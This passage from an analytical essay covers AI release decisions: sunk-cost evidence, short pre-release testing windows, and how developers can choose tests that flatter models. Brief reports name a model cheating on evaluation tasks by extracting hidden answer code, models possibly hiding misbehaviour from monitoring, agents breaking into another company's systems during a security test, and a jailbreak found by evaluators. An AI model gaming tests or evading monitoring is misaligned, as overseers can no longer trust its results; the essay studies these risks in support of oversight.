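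A follow-up by Arkes and Blumer may be more relevant to safety testing. They asked other students to estimate the chance that the plane would be a financial success. The average estimate was 41% among students whose company had already invested and 34% among those whose company had not. Past spending seems to have changed students' beliefs as well as their choices.

In the worked example, the sunk-cost bias took the form of an extra $200 million in favour of release, which a careful finance department might notice. It would be harder to notice if managers persuaded themselves that the model was safer than it is. Suppose *q* is really 0.24, but their attachment to the model lowers their estimate to 0.18. They would apply the correct rule with a limit of 0.20, release the model and have records that appeared to justify the decision. This is an extrapolation, because the students were judging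 profit and the difference was only seven points. But safety tests are often open to interpretation, which leaves room for wishful thinking.

In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), as Arkes and Blumer describe it, business students who felt responsible for an earlier decision put more money into the option they had chosen if it had failed than if it had succeeded. This is called escalation of commitment, and one explanation is that people invest more to avoid admitting that they wasted the first investment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that such experiments usually change whether the first investment succeeds without directly changing how much people have spent, so the results can't show whether spending more makes escalation worse. They cite a 2022 study by Negrini and others in which paying more up front seemed to make people less committed.

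Arkes and Blumer's own evidence on responsibility was mixed. When they described the airline as someone else's company, 37 of 58 students (64%) would have finished the plane, compared with 85% of those who imagined running it. When they asked students to choose between two ski trips, whether the students had paid for the trips or won them made no clear difference. In the version where they had paid, one trip cost $100 and the other, which they expected to enjoy more, cost $50. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics.

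The research is hard to summarise in one number. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Roth, Robbert and Straus that found a medium-sized average effect, which depended on many other factors. Much of the research uses imagined situations like the airline question. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) reports two experiments with 395 people that cast doubt on whether the widely used scenarios all measure the same tendency. A large effect in one scenario may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

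Experiments with real consequences show smaller or less consistent effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,806 people online and randomly charged them $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a paid counting task. Participants knew the possible prices in advance, so a high price was not a sign of a better task. They worked for just under 14 minutes on average, and those who paid the most worked about 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid the least. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

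The same researchers varied how long people had to wait before they could skip an advertisement on YouTube, across 11,328 videos. A longer wait did not significantly change how long people spent on the video overall, but more people left before it started playing.

They also list field experiments on water purification, mosquito nets and tutorials that found no sunk-cost effect. In another, on school uniforms in Ecuador, paying seemed to increase attendance. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an earlier finding about sunk mental effort.

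In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell found clearer signs of the effect. They had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for one that was better by any sensible standard, but 23% kept the one they had earned. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it, explained only about a third of this. Most people switched, though, and the better option was unusually easy to recognise.

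In eight experiments with 6,076 people, Olivola (2018, *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*) found that money already spent can sway people's decisions even when somebody else spent it. If this holds inside companies, giving the release decision to a manager who did not approve the training run would not necessarily remove the bias.

In two of their three experiments, Hamzagic and colleagues found that sunk costs influenced people less when carrying on would hurt someone. In one scenario, a babysitter has spent $50 on cinema tickets and one of the children is terrified by the film. The finding is mildly encouraging, because the reason to reject a model is often that it might harm people. But unlike the babysitter, who can see the frightened child, a developer has only an estimated probability of harm to strangers.

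### Companies that paid too much for an acquisition

Experiments in which students spend imaginary money may not predict how experienced executives behave. But executives are difficult to study, because people who pay more for something usually wanted it more. If a company keeps an expensive acquisition longer than a cheap one, it may have had better reasons to buy the expensive one. In a useful test, the price would change after the company had committed to buying, for reasons unrelated to the quality of what it bought.

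*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines sunk costs in company takeovers. In some deals, the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If its share price rises between signing and completion, a period of about three and a half months on average, the acquisition costs more. Guenzel used only the part of the price change that came from movements in the overall stock market, since the rest might reflect news about the buyer. He compared 279 acquisitions that the buyers later sold with similar ones they kept.

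Companies were less likely to sell a business they had bought if market movements had happened to raise its price. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles of these movements was small, at 8.5 percentage points, or roughly $8 million on a typical $99 million deal paid for entirely in shares. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile reduced the rate of later sales by 8% to 9% in relative terms, so if ten in a hundred companies would otherwise have sold, about nine did.

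Several checks support the interpretation. Market movements did not predict whether the buyer later sold the business when they left the purchase price unchanged, either because the purchase was already complete or because the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of dollars. The effect was also 30% to 50% smaller after the chief executive who made the acquisition left. Guenzel found no sign that younger chief executives, who have more of their careers to protect, were responsible for the effect. It was stronger among executives who were probably less sophisticated, judging mainly by the size of their companies. He concludes that managers' psychology is an important part of the explanation.

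This goes against the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, which accepts that convincing examples tend to come from organisations but attributes them mostly to non-psychological causes such as competition. Guenzel has the better evidence on takeovers, because competition gives a company no obvious reason to respond to an accidental change in a price it has already paid. He can't say exactly how much the companies lost by waiting, because detailed data on sale prices and the businesses' cash flows are scarce.

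Takeovers and frontier models both involve a large investment and a senior manager whose name is attached to it. But the owner of a disappointing business can put off selling it for years without formally deciding to keep it, whereas a model stays unreleased until its developer decides to release it. In Guenzel's cases, inertia and the sunk-cost bias both favored keeping the business. For a finished model, the sunk-cost bias would favor release, while inertia would favor leaving it unreleased unless the company has already set a launch date.

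### Small drug firms with one candidate

Drug development is the closest parallel to a release decision. A company has a finished candidate, tests it on people and must decide from ambiguous results whether to go ahead. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had drugs on the market and many more in development, with early-stage firms, which had nothing on the market and often only one or two candidates. A drug goes through Phase I, a small trial that mainly tests safety, then Phase II, a larger trial that tests both safety and effectiveness, and finally Phase III, which can involve thousands of patients.

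The early-stage firms were quicker to go ahead, and their drugs then did worse:

| | Early-stage firms | Mature firms |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 59 of 96 (61%) | 63 of 139 (45%) |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Those Phase II drugs that reached Phase III within three years | 8 of 59 (14%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |

Early-stage firms with more cash were more likely to advance drugs that got no further than Phase II. Firms with at least $30 million moved 31 of 41 drugs into Phase II, and only one of the 31 reached Phase III. Firms with less cash moved only about half of their drugs into Phase II, and a quarter of those reached Phase III.

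Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a decision rule much like the one for releasing a model. The firm should go ahead if the expected payoff from success, minus the cost of the next trial, is at least what it could get by abandoning the drug. Managers also count a private benefit, *b*, in favour of going ahead, because dropping the firm's only candidate may force it to close or start again in a field where their expertise is worth less. At a mature company, more senior managers make the decision, and they have no reason to prefer any particular drug because they have others to advance.

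Past spending does not appear in this rule either. The study therefore provides evidence about managers who have a personal stake and nothing else to offer, but little evidence about the sunk-cost fallacy itself. In the release example, a private benefit worth $200 million to the managers would raise the limit on *q* from 0.20 to 0.24, exactly as the bias did. Guedj and Scharfstein note that *b* could also represent over-optimism.

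There are other possible explanations for the pattern. Small firms might reasonably take more chances if their successful drugs earned more, but the drugs that reached the market sold less, averaging about $13 million in first-year sales compared with $100 million for mature companies' drugs. Larger companies may also be better at running trials, as other researchers have suggested. Arora et al. (2009), in *Firm Type, Scale, Scope, and Selection Effects in Drug Development*, warn that commercial considerations affect which compounds a company chooses to test, so differences in success rates don't straightforwardly measure ability. The pattern among cash-rich firms is hard to explain by inexperience alone, though the comparison depends on only a few dozen drugs.

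How much of this applies to AI depends on the developer. A company with one important model and no other product resembles an early-stage drug firm. Anthropic and OpenAI sell several models and are closer to the mature drug companies, so on this evidence they should find it easier to reject one. But their models are less independent of each other than a drug company's drugs are, since several may share a faulty base model. A large developer that has fallen behind may also see its next model as the only one that matters.

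A shortage of cash would probably affect drug firms and AI developers differently. A drug firm needs new money to continue developing a drug, and a Phase II trial cost large companies of the period about $24 million on average, so a shortage of cash made small firms more selective. An AI developer can release a finished model fairly cheaply, but rejecting it may require another expensive training run, so a shortage of cash would push a small AI company towards release.

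The most important difference is that a bad decision about a drug was usually caught before the drug went on sale. When a small firm took a weak drug into Phase II, patients spent time on a treatment that mostly did not work, but the trial exposed the problem and the firm usually stopped. The Food and Drug Administration also had to approve any drug before it could be sold. Only about 9% of the drugs that early-stage firms moved quickly into Phase II eventually won approval, compared with 29% for mature companies. A developer that releases a model has usually made the final decision itself, and any later test of that decision takes place among its customers. If AI managers favour their own candidate as strongly as these drug managers did, more of the resulting harm is likely to reach the public.

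### What a study of AI developers would need

None of these experiments and company studies measured the sunk-cost effect inside an AI developer. Tsoy's model is about AI companies, but it is purely theoretical and leaves out training costs already paid. The size of the effect on release decisions must therefore still be inferred from studies of students, acquisitions and drugs. The fifth of *K* used in the worked example is not based on any measurement.

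Researchers might measure this effect by adapting Guenzel's method. The rental price of chips can change during a training run, and so can the time a developer loses to broken hardware. Either could make one model more expensive than another without making it any better or safer. If developers were more willing to release the more expensive models after similar test results, past spending would be the likely reason. Developers produce few frontier models each year, so the study would need to cover many companies or include smaller models. Researchers would also need to know which models each company rejected, how much it spent on them and what its tests found.

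## Short testing windows before release

In the release rule, *q* was the chance that a finished model is unsafe. A developer estimates *q* mostly by testing, often after its managers have set a launch date. The testing window is the time between evaluators' first access to a model and its planned release. Published windows for outside evaluators of recent frontier models range from three working days to about four weeks. A short window makes evaluators more likely to miss a rare fault and leaves the developer less time to act on the faults they find.

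### What evaluators have to fit in

Evaluators need working access to the model and some background on how it was built. They then have to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation, which may involve rewriting their instructions, building tools for the model or training it further on examples of a task. A model that fails a task at first may succeed a few days later, once evaluators have learned how to set it up.

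METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, evaluated OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. In a statement that Briefly excerpts from TechCrunch, METR said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected that more effort could have produced higher scores. METR had a similar difficulty with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It found that o1-preview did no better than existing public models but could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities.

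Evaluators also try to provoke misuse, a practice known as red teaming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, and that OpenAI's outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI lacked what it needed to test that version properly.

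Analysis can take longer than the tests themselves. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Someone had to review the attempts to decide which were legitimate, and METR still did not consider any of its figures robust.

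Suppose evaluators find a serious fault on the sixth day of a seven-day window, and fixing and retesting the model takes two weeks. The developer must postpone the launch by almost two weeks, release a model it knows to be faulty, or launch something else. If the delay cost 10% of sales, as in the earlier illustration, a company of Anthropic's size would lose roughly $160 million after expenses. With a four-week window, the developer could fix and retest the model with a week to spare and lose no sales, so only the short window gives it a financial reason to play down the fault.

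### How many sessions it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 1,000, on average, and that sessions are independent of each other. The chance that *n* sessions all go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

With 300 sessions this is about 26%, so evaluators would probably see nothing wrong. With 3,000 sessions it is about 95%.

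Evaluators who have seen no failures can also work backwards to the highest failure rate that their results leave plausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Sessions without a failure | Chance of having caught a 1-in-1,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
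|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 26% | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 95% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Even the third row may not be very reassuring for a popular product. If customers start a million sessions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a thousand failures a day.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three thousand small variations on one question provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and an attacker who searches for a weakness will find it more often than an ordinary customer would. If the developer changes the model to fix a failure, the earlier sessions are evidence about a different version, and evaluators need another 3,000 clean sessions to support the same bound. A window just long enough for one round of testing is therefore too short if the model fails.

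Long tasks make large samples hard to collect. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test set to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a skilled person eight hours or more. If a model attempted each of the 31 once and never misbehaved, the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate on such tasks would still be about 9%. Running each task several times helps, but less than adding new tasks would. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also tried discarding every attempt in which the model had cheated. This left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

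A developer with enough chips can run many long tasks at once. If each run takes eight hours, one copy of the model finishes 21 runs in a week, so 143 copies could complete 3,000. Checking the results is harder to speed up. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each run would need 1,500 hours, or about 38 working weeks. Other AI models can do much of this review, but their mistakes then affect the results.

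A developer might also stop testing sooner than the public would want. In the earlier worked example, release was worth $3 billion if nothing went wrong, and replacing the model was worth $2 billion. An unsafe model cost the developer $5 billion and the public as a whole $50 billion. Suppose *q*, the probability that the model is unsafe, starts at 0.10, and every unsafe model fails on average once in 1,000 sessions. After 300 clean sessions *q* falls to about 0.08, and after 3,000 it falls to about 0.005. The developer's limit was 0.20, so it would release the model after either test. The public's limit was 0.02, and *q* falls below that only after the longer test.

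The longer test is 69 percentage points more likely to catch an unsafe model. Each unsafe model it catches saves the developer $4 billion, the difference between a replacement worth $2 billion and a net loss of $2 billion. Since only one model in ten is unsafe, the extra testing is worth about $276 million to the developer on average, enough to justify roughly three weeks of delay at the earlier figure of $86 million a week. The same testing is worth about $3.4 billion to the public. A developer that compares only its own costs and benefits can therefore choose too short a testing window even if it correctly ignores sunk costs.

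### Published testing times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest collection of testing times. The blogger miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results, using evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. Some of the figures also appear in other sources. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR's work on them lasted 15 days. METR reports that it got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release, according to the copy of its report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

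| Model | Outside evaluator | Reported time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI, METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, four of notice | METR |
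| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | OpenAI |

These figures do not form a clear trend. They cover only cases in which somebody published a duration, and some count total access while others count time spent working. For example, an evaluator that gets a model seven days before launch may have to deliver its findings after five days.

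Nearly all of these testing windows are shorter than standard-setters recommend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that METR received 20 business days before release, and METR spent three of those four weeks testing it.

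Anthropic gave outside evaluators some of the shortest testing windows. For Sonnet 4.5, it acknowledged giving them "fairly short notice". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, ahead of a launch on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one, though to its credit it disclosed this in the system card.

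Some evaluations are published only after the model is on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to its past reports, including one on GPT-4o dated 7 August 2024, twelve weeks after the launch. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in April 2025, more than a month after release. Customers could not have seen the findings before publication, though the developers may have.

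### What staff and testers told newspapers

The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had rushed the tests of GPT-4o before launching it that May. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week despite complaints from employees, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model before this testing began.

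A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs these evaluations, confirmed the single week and conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI had not cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. The two sides agree on the length of the final round but disagree about whether it was adequate.

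The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. The team did dry runs in the weeks before launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with senior managers that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible plan, because a company with a tested substitute can much more easily reject a new model, even late in the process. OpenAI never had to use the plan, so nobody knows whether managers would have followed it under pressure.

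Miclchen quotes GPT-4o's system card as saying that red teamers also had access to various snapshots of the model from early March, about two and a half months before launch. The model's testing period can therefore be described as one week or ten, depending on which tests and which version one counts.

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess OpenAI's models and that the tests had become less thorough. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes these claims to eight people familiar with the matter. Testing for GPT-4, released in March 2023, had lasted six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week and that one current tester called the change reckless.

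That comparison probably overstates the fall in testing time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, which fits a testing period of about six months, but it did not report in the system card how long each expert had access. METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, longer than "just days" suggests. The anonymous testers may well have been describing other groups, other models or the last round of tests. Their accounts are evidence that some people had very little time, but not of how much the average tester's time fell.

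The complaints also covered which models OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to test for dangerous uses, such as creating biological weapons, by training models further on specialised data, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required this extra training and said that it documented its methods openly.

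The other complaint was that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, testing early loses little and gives the developer more time to fix problems. But even a little further training can change how a model responds to dangerous requests, and the 3/*n* bound applies only to the version that evaluators tested. Repeating a sample of the tests on the final version would show whether the earlier results still held.

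METR tested earlier checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but according to OpenAI's system card, outside assessors as a group received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR had tested only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

### Testing of the 2026 models

OpenAI's arrangements with METR had improved in some ways by June 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR did not report how long it had access. Its main worry was that models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring, and it wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot check for this because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An extra week or two of testing would not have made that check possible.

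OpenAI described the testing of GPT-5.6 as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". The phrase could mean more days, more people or more computing, and OpenAI used it while promoting the model. The company did let expert organisations and trusted partners try the model in a preview before the general launch. A staged release can allow more time for useful testing, provided the developer is willing to halt the release if the preview goes badly.

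In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship. OpenAI says Astra had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. The Dukakis Institute also mentions a restricted period before employees could use Astra as a coding agent.

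These measures moved one check to an earlier stage, before the company had begun to rely on the model. They are not evidence that outside evaluators had more time than before the incident. METR published a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its website lists a broader risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October. That exercise was much longer than any launch window in the table, but it does not replace testing a particular model before its release. It is still unclear whether launch windows have lengthened since the summer.

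### Why counting days can mislead

A developer can test a model throughout its training, so that the final week of testing only confirms earlier findings. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5, although Microsoft is hardly independent, as a large investor in OpenAI. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that developers should ideally assess some risks before or during training, since a model can be dangerous inside the company before its release. On this view, starting the tests late is a bigger problem than having a short final window.

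Automation also lets evaluators do more in a day. OpenAI says its automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip. Ten thousand such chips could do that in about three days. For short conversations, automation largely answers the statistical objection, because a developer can run 3,000 sessions, or three million, over a weekend. It helps less with long agent tasks, where people have to check what happened. A search that looks for the wrong kind of fault will also miss the one that matters, however long it runs.

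Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI says it will keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 while it is in use, and will reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that customers report. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours. Monitoring works best against faults that repeatedly cause small harms, but it comes too late if the first serious failure is catastrophic.

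Monitoring may be patchy. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they had in use, and only 9% of small firms did. Those organisations mostly use AI rather than develop it, and a frontier developer presumably monitors its own models more closely.

Together these arguments show that a model with a one-week window before release may have been tested for longer than a week. They apply much less to outside evaluators. A developer can work on its model for months, but an evaluator that first sees it eight days before launch has only eight days, and the people with no stake in the release need the time most. Anthropic's earlier tests could not make up for Apollo's short access to Opus 4.6.

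### Competition, launch dates and sunk cost

The people who complained to newspapers blamed competition and deadlines, not money already spent. Sources for the Financial Times report said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. In the Washington Post's account, the pressure came from a date chosen by the company's leaders. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described safety work rushed to meet a "shipping date". Williams and Scurrell also attribute compressed testing to competitive pressure, but they assert this without measuring it.

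Competition and launch dates affect forward value, so even a developer with no sunk-cost bias would consider them. The worked example shows that the losses from delay can lead such a developer to choose a short window. A launch date may also turn a preference into a fixed plan. Once managers have told customers the date and invited staff to a party, the burden of justification moves from those who want that date to those who want a later one.

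If sunk cost shortened testing windows, more expensive models should get less testing. METR's access to two OpenAI models fits this prediction. It had GPT-4.5, probably OpenAI's most expensive model to train up to then, for seven days, and GPT-5, which used less training compute, for about four weeks. But METR and OpenAI had more than five months between the two launches to improve their arrangements, and two models are weak evidence. The smaller o1-mini also got twice as many days of testing as o1-preview, but perhaps because it was ready first.

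The length of a testing window is poor evidence of sunk-cost bias, because developers usually choose it before they know the results, and escalation of commitment concerns what people do after bad news. Cases in which evaluators found something serious and the developer had to decide whether to extend the window are more informative. With GPT-5.5, AISI found a jailbreak, and OpenAI launched the model before AISI could verify the repair. OpenAI would have made the same decision whether it trusted its own tests, feared losing ground to a rival or was unwilling to let an expensive model sit idle.

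## Why a test run by the seller proves less

Outsiders often can't check a developer's claim that its model is safe, as when AISI could not check OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5. They have to rely on the word of the company that wants to sell the model. The company may be truthful, but it chose the tests, decided when to stop testing, and could retrain the model after every failure. Economists who study salesmen, prosecutors and drug companies have worked out how much evidence an announcement of success provides when the announcer has this kind of control.

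### Why sellers sometimes publish bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains how buyers can keep a seller from benefiting by publishing only good results. Suppose a man sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He may say as little as he likes about the contents, but he can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later and can hold him to his word. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have promised at least three. If he promises at least six, they should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If buyers reason this way, the seller does best to give the true number, even if it is low.

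Grossman's seller has no competitors and will never see his customers again, so he has a strong incentive to mislead them. Like Grossman, Milgrom (1981) concluded in *Good News and Bad News* that the seller discloses everything. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can withhold them but not falsify them, and the buyer treats anything withheld as unfavourable. If this applied to AI, a developer would publish even a poor result on a test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, because outsiders would otherwise suspect something worse.

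The argument works only if buyers notice when a seller withholds information. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Apple buyers know there is a number to report, but readers of a system card don't know how many tests the developer ran.

Suppose 70% of finished models are safe and a perfect safety test exists. A developer runs it on half of its models, chosen at random, and publishes only the good results. If it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders should lower their confidence that the model is safe from 70% to only about 54%, because the developer may not have tested it. If they knew it tested every model, silence would prove the model unsafe. A law that required developers to publish results but not to run tests could therefore backfire, because a developer that expected bad results might choose not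 to test.

Bad news is more likely to come out when someone else already knows it. Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had given no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, but Apollo could presumably have revealed this itself.

### Other conditions that AI tests don't meet

Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's theory, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of results, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a safe model passes any one test 90% of the time, an unsafe model passes half the time, and the tests are independent. If a developer names five tests in advance and its model passes all five, a reader who was 70% confident that the model is safe should become about 98% confident. If the developer runs 20 tests and reports the best five, it could still truthfully write "the model passed these five tests". But even an unsafe model will have five passes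 to report more than 99% of the time, so the reader's confidence should stay at about 70%.

Many claims about safety are also hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model blocked 99% of a published list of jailbreaks is more like the diamond's weight, provided outsiders can test the same version. But if the developer claims that the model won't help anyone build a weapon, people may not know even years later whether that was true, because an attacker is unlikely to name the software he used.

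A seller's incentive to disclose also depends on what buyers will pay. The apple seller says how many apples are in the box because buyers pay less for a box that may be empty. But a company that buys an AI model to write software may pay just as much for one that could help a stranger attack a hospital. When most of the possible harm falls on people who aren't customers, the developer loses few sales by staying silent about it.

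Some customers may not have thought about the danger. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) studies a monopolist with some customers who know that its product might have harmful effects and others who don't. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Disclosing a mild fault could reassure customers who fear a serious one, but it would alarm those who had expected none.

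### Choosing a test that most models will pass

Even a developer that has to publish all its results can gain by choosing what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation but decides how to investigate. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation were perfect, she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of those it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

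A developer can use the same method. Suppose again that 70% of models are safe, and that its audience, meaning regulators and customers, accepts a model only if it is at least 90% confident that the model is safe. Without a test, the audience accepts nothing. With a perfect test, it accepts 70% of models. Now suppose the developer chooses a test that every safe model passes, along with a share *x* of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the audience's confidence should be

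0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*x*).

This equals 0.9 when *x* is about 0.26. The developer can therefore pass every safe model and about 26% of the unsafe ones, which is about 78% of all models, without making a false statement.

A developer doesn't have to rig a test to make an unsafe model more likely to pass. If about a quarter of unsafe models misbehave only during long tasks, the developer could run a thorough and competent test made up entirely of short conversations, and it would miss those models.

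Such a test leaves the audience no better off than if it rejected every model. The audience requires 90% confidence that a model is safe, which implies that accepting one unsafe model does as much harm as accepting nine safe ones does good. Out of 100 models, it accepts 70 safe ones and about 7.8 unsafe ones, so the harm cancels the benefit.

A stricter audience leaves the developer less room:

| Confidence the audience requires | Unsafe models that pass | All models that pass |
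|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 88% |
| 90% | 26% | 78% |
| 95% | 12% | 74% |
| 99% | 2% | 71% |

If the audience required only 70%, it would accept every model without a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the persuader gains nothing by providing information when the audience already does what he wants. Customers who buy a model on launch day, before outside evaluators publish their findings, therefore give the developer little commercial reason to run a revealing test.

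These results assume that the audience knows how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow say this is realistic in medical research. Major journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and drug companies submit their trial designs to the Food and Drug Administration in advance. AI developers usually describe their tests in a system card at launch, when they already know the results. If the audience believes that a test misses 26% of unsafe models and it really misses 60%, a pass justifies about 80% confidence that the model is safe, instead of 90%.

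An audience that can't see the test design may become more suspicious. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the audience is fully rational, no other way of communicating serves a persuader better than committing to a test the audience can see. A developer with a sceptical audience should therefore want to publish its test plan before it knows the results. It gains from keeping the plan vague only if the audience is too trusting.

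People may well be too trusting of evidence chosen by the person presenting it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which one participant played a researcher who could use private information to pick a favourable sample, and another decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. This is a single experiment, and AI customers may behave differently, but it suggests that a seller who chooses the evidence keeps an advantage even when buyers are suspicious.

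A test can also have gaps that nobody intended. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. They add that internal testers are mostly technically trained adults, who look for the failures they can imagine and may miss how a child or a confused elderly person would use the system. Williams and Scurrell don't measure either tendency. If a test misses a quarter of unsafe models, a pass justifies the same confidence whether the developer chose the gap or overlooked it.

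### Stopping while the results are good

A developer can get nearly the same outcome with an ordinary test by choosing when to stop. Suppose one round of testing passes 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the audience is initially 70% confident that a model is safe, a pass raises its confidence to just over 90%, and a failure lowers it to about 37%. If the developer ran exactly one round on every model, the audience would accept 62% of them.

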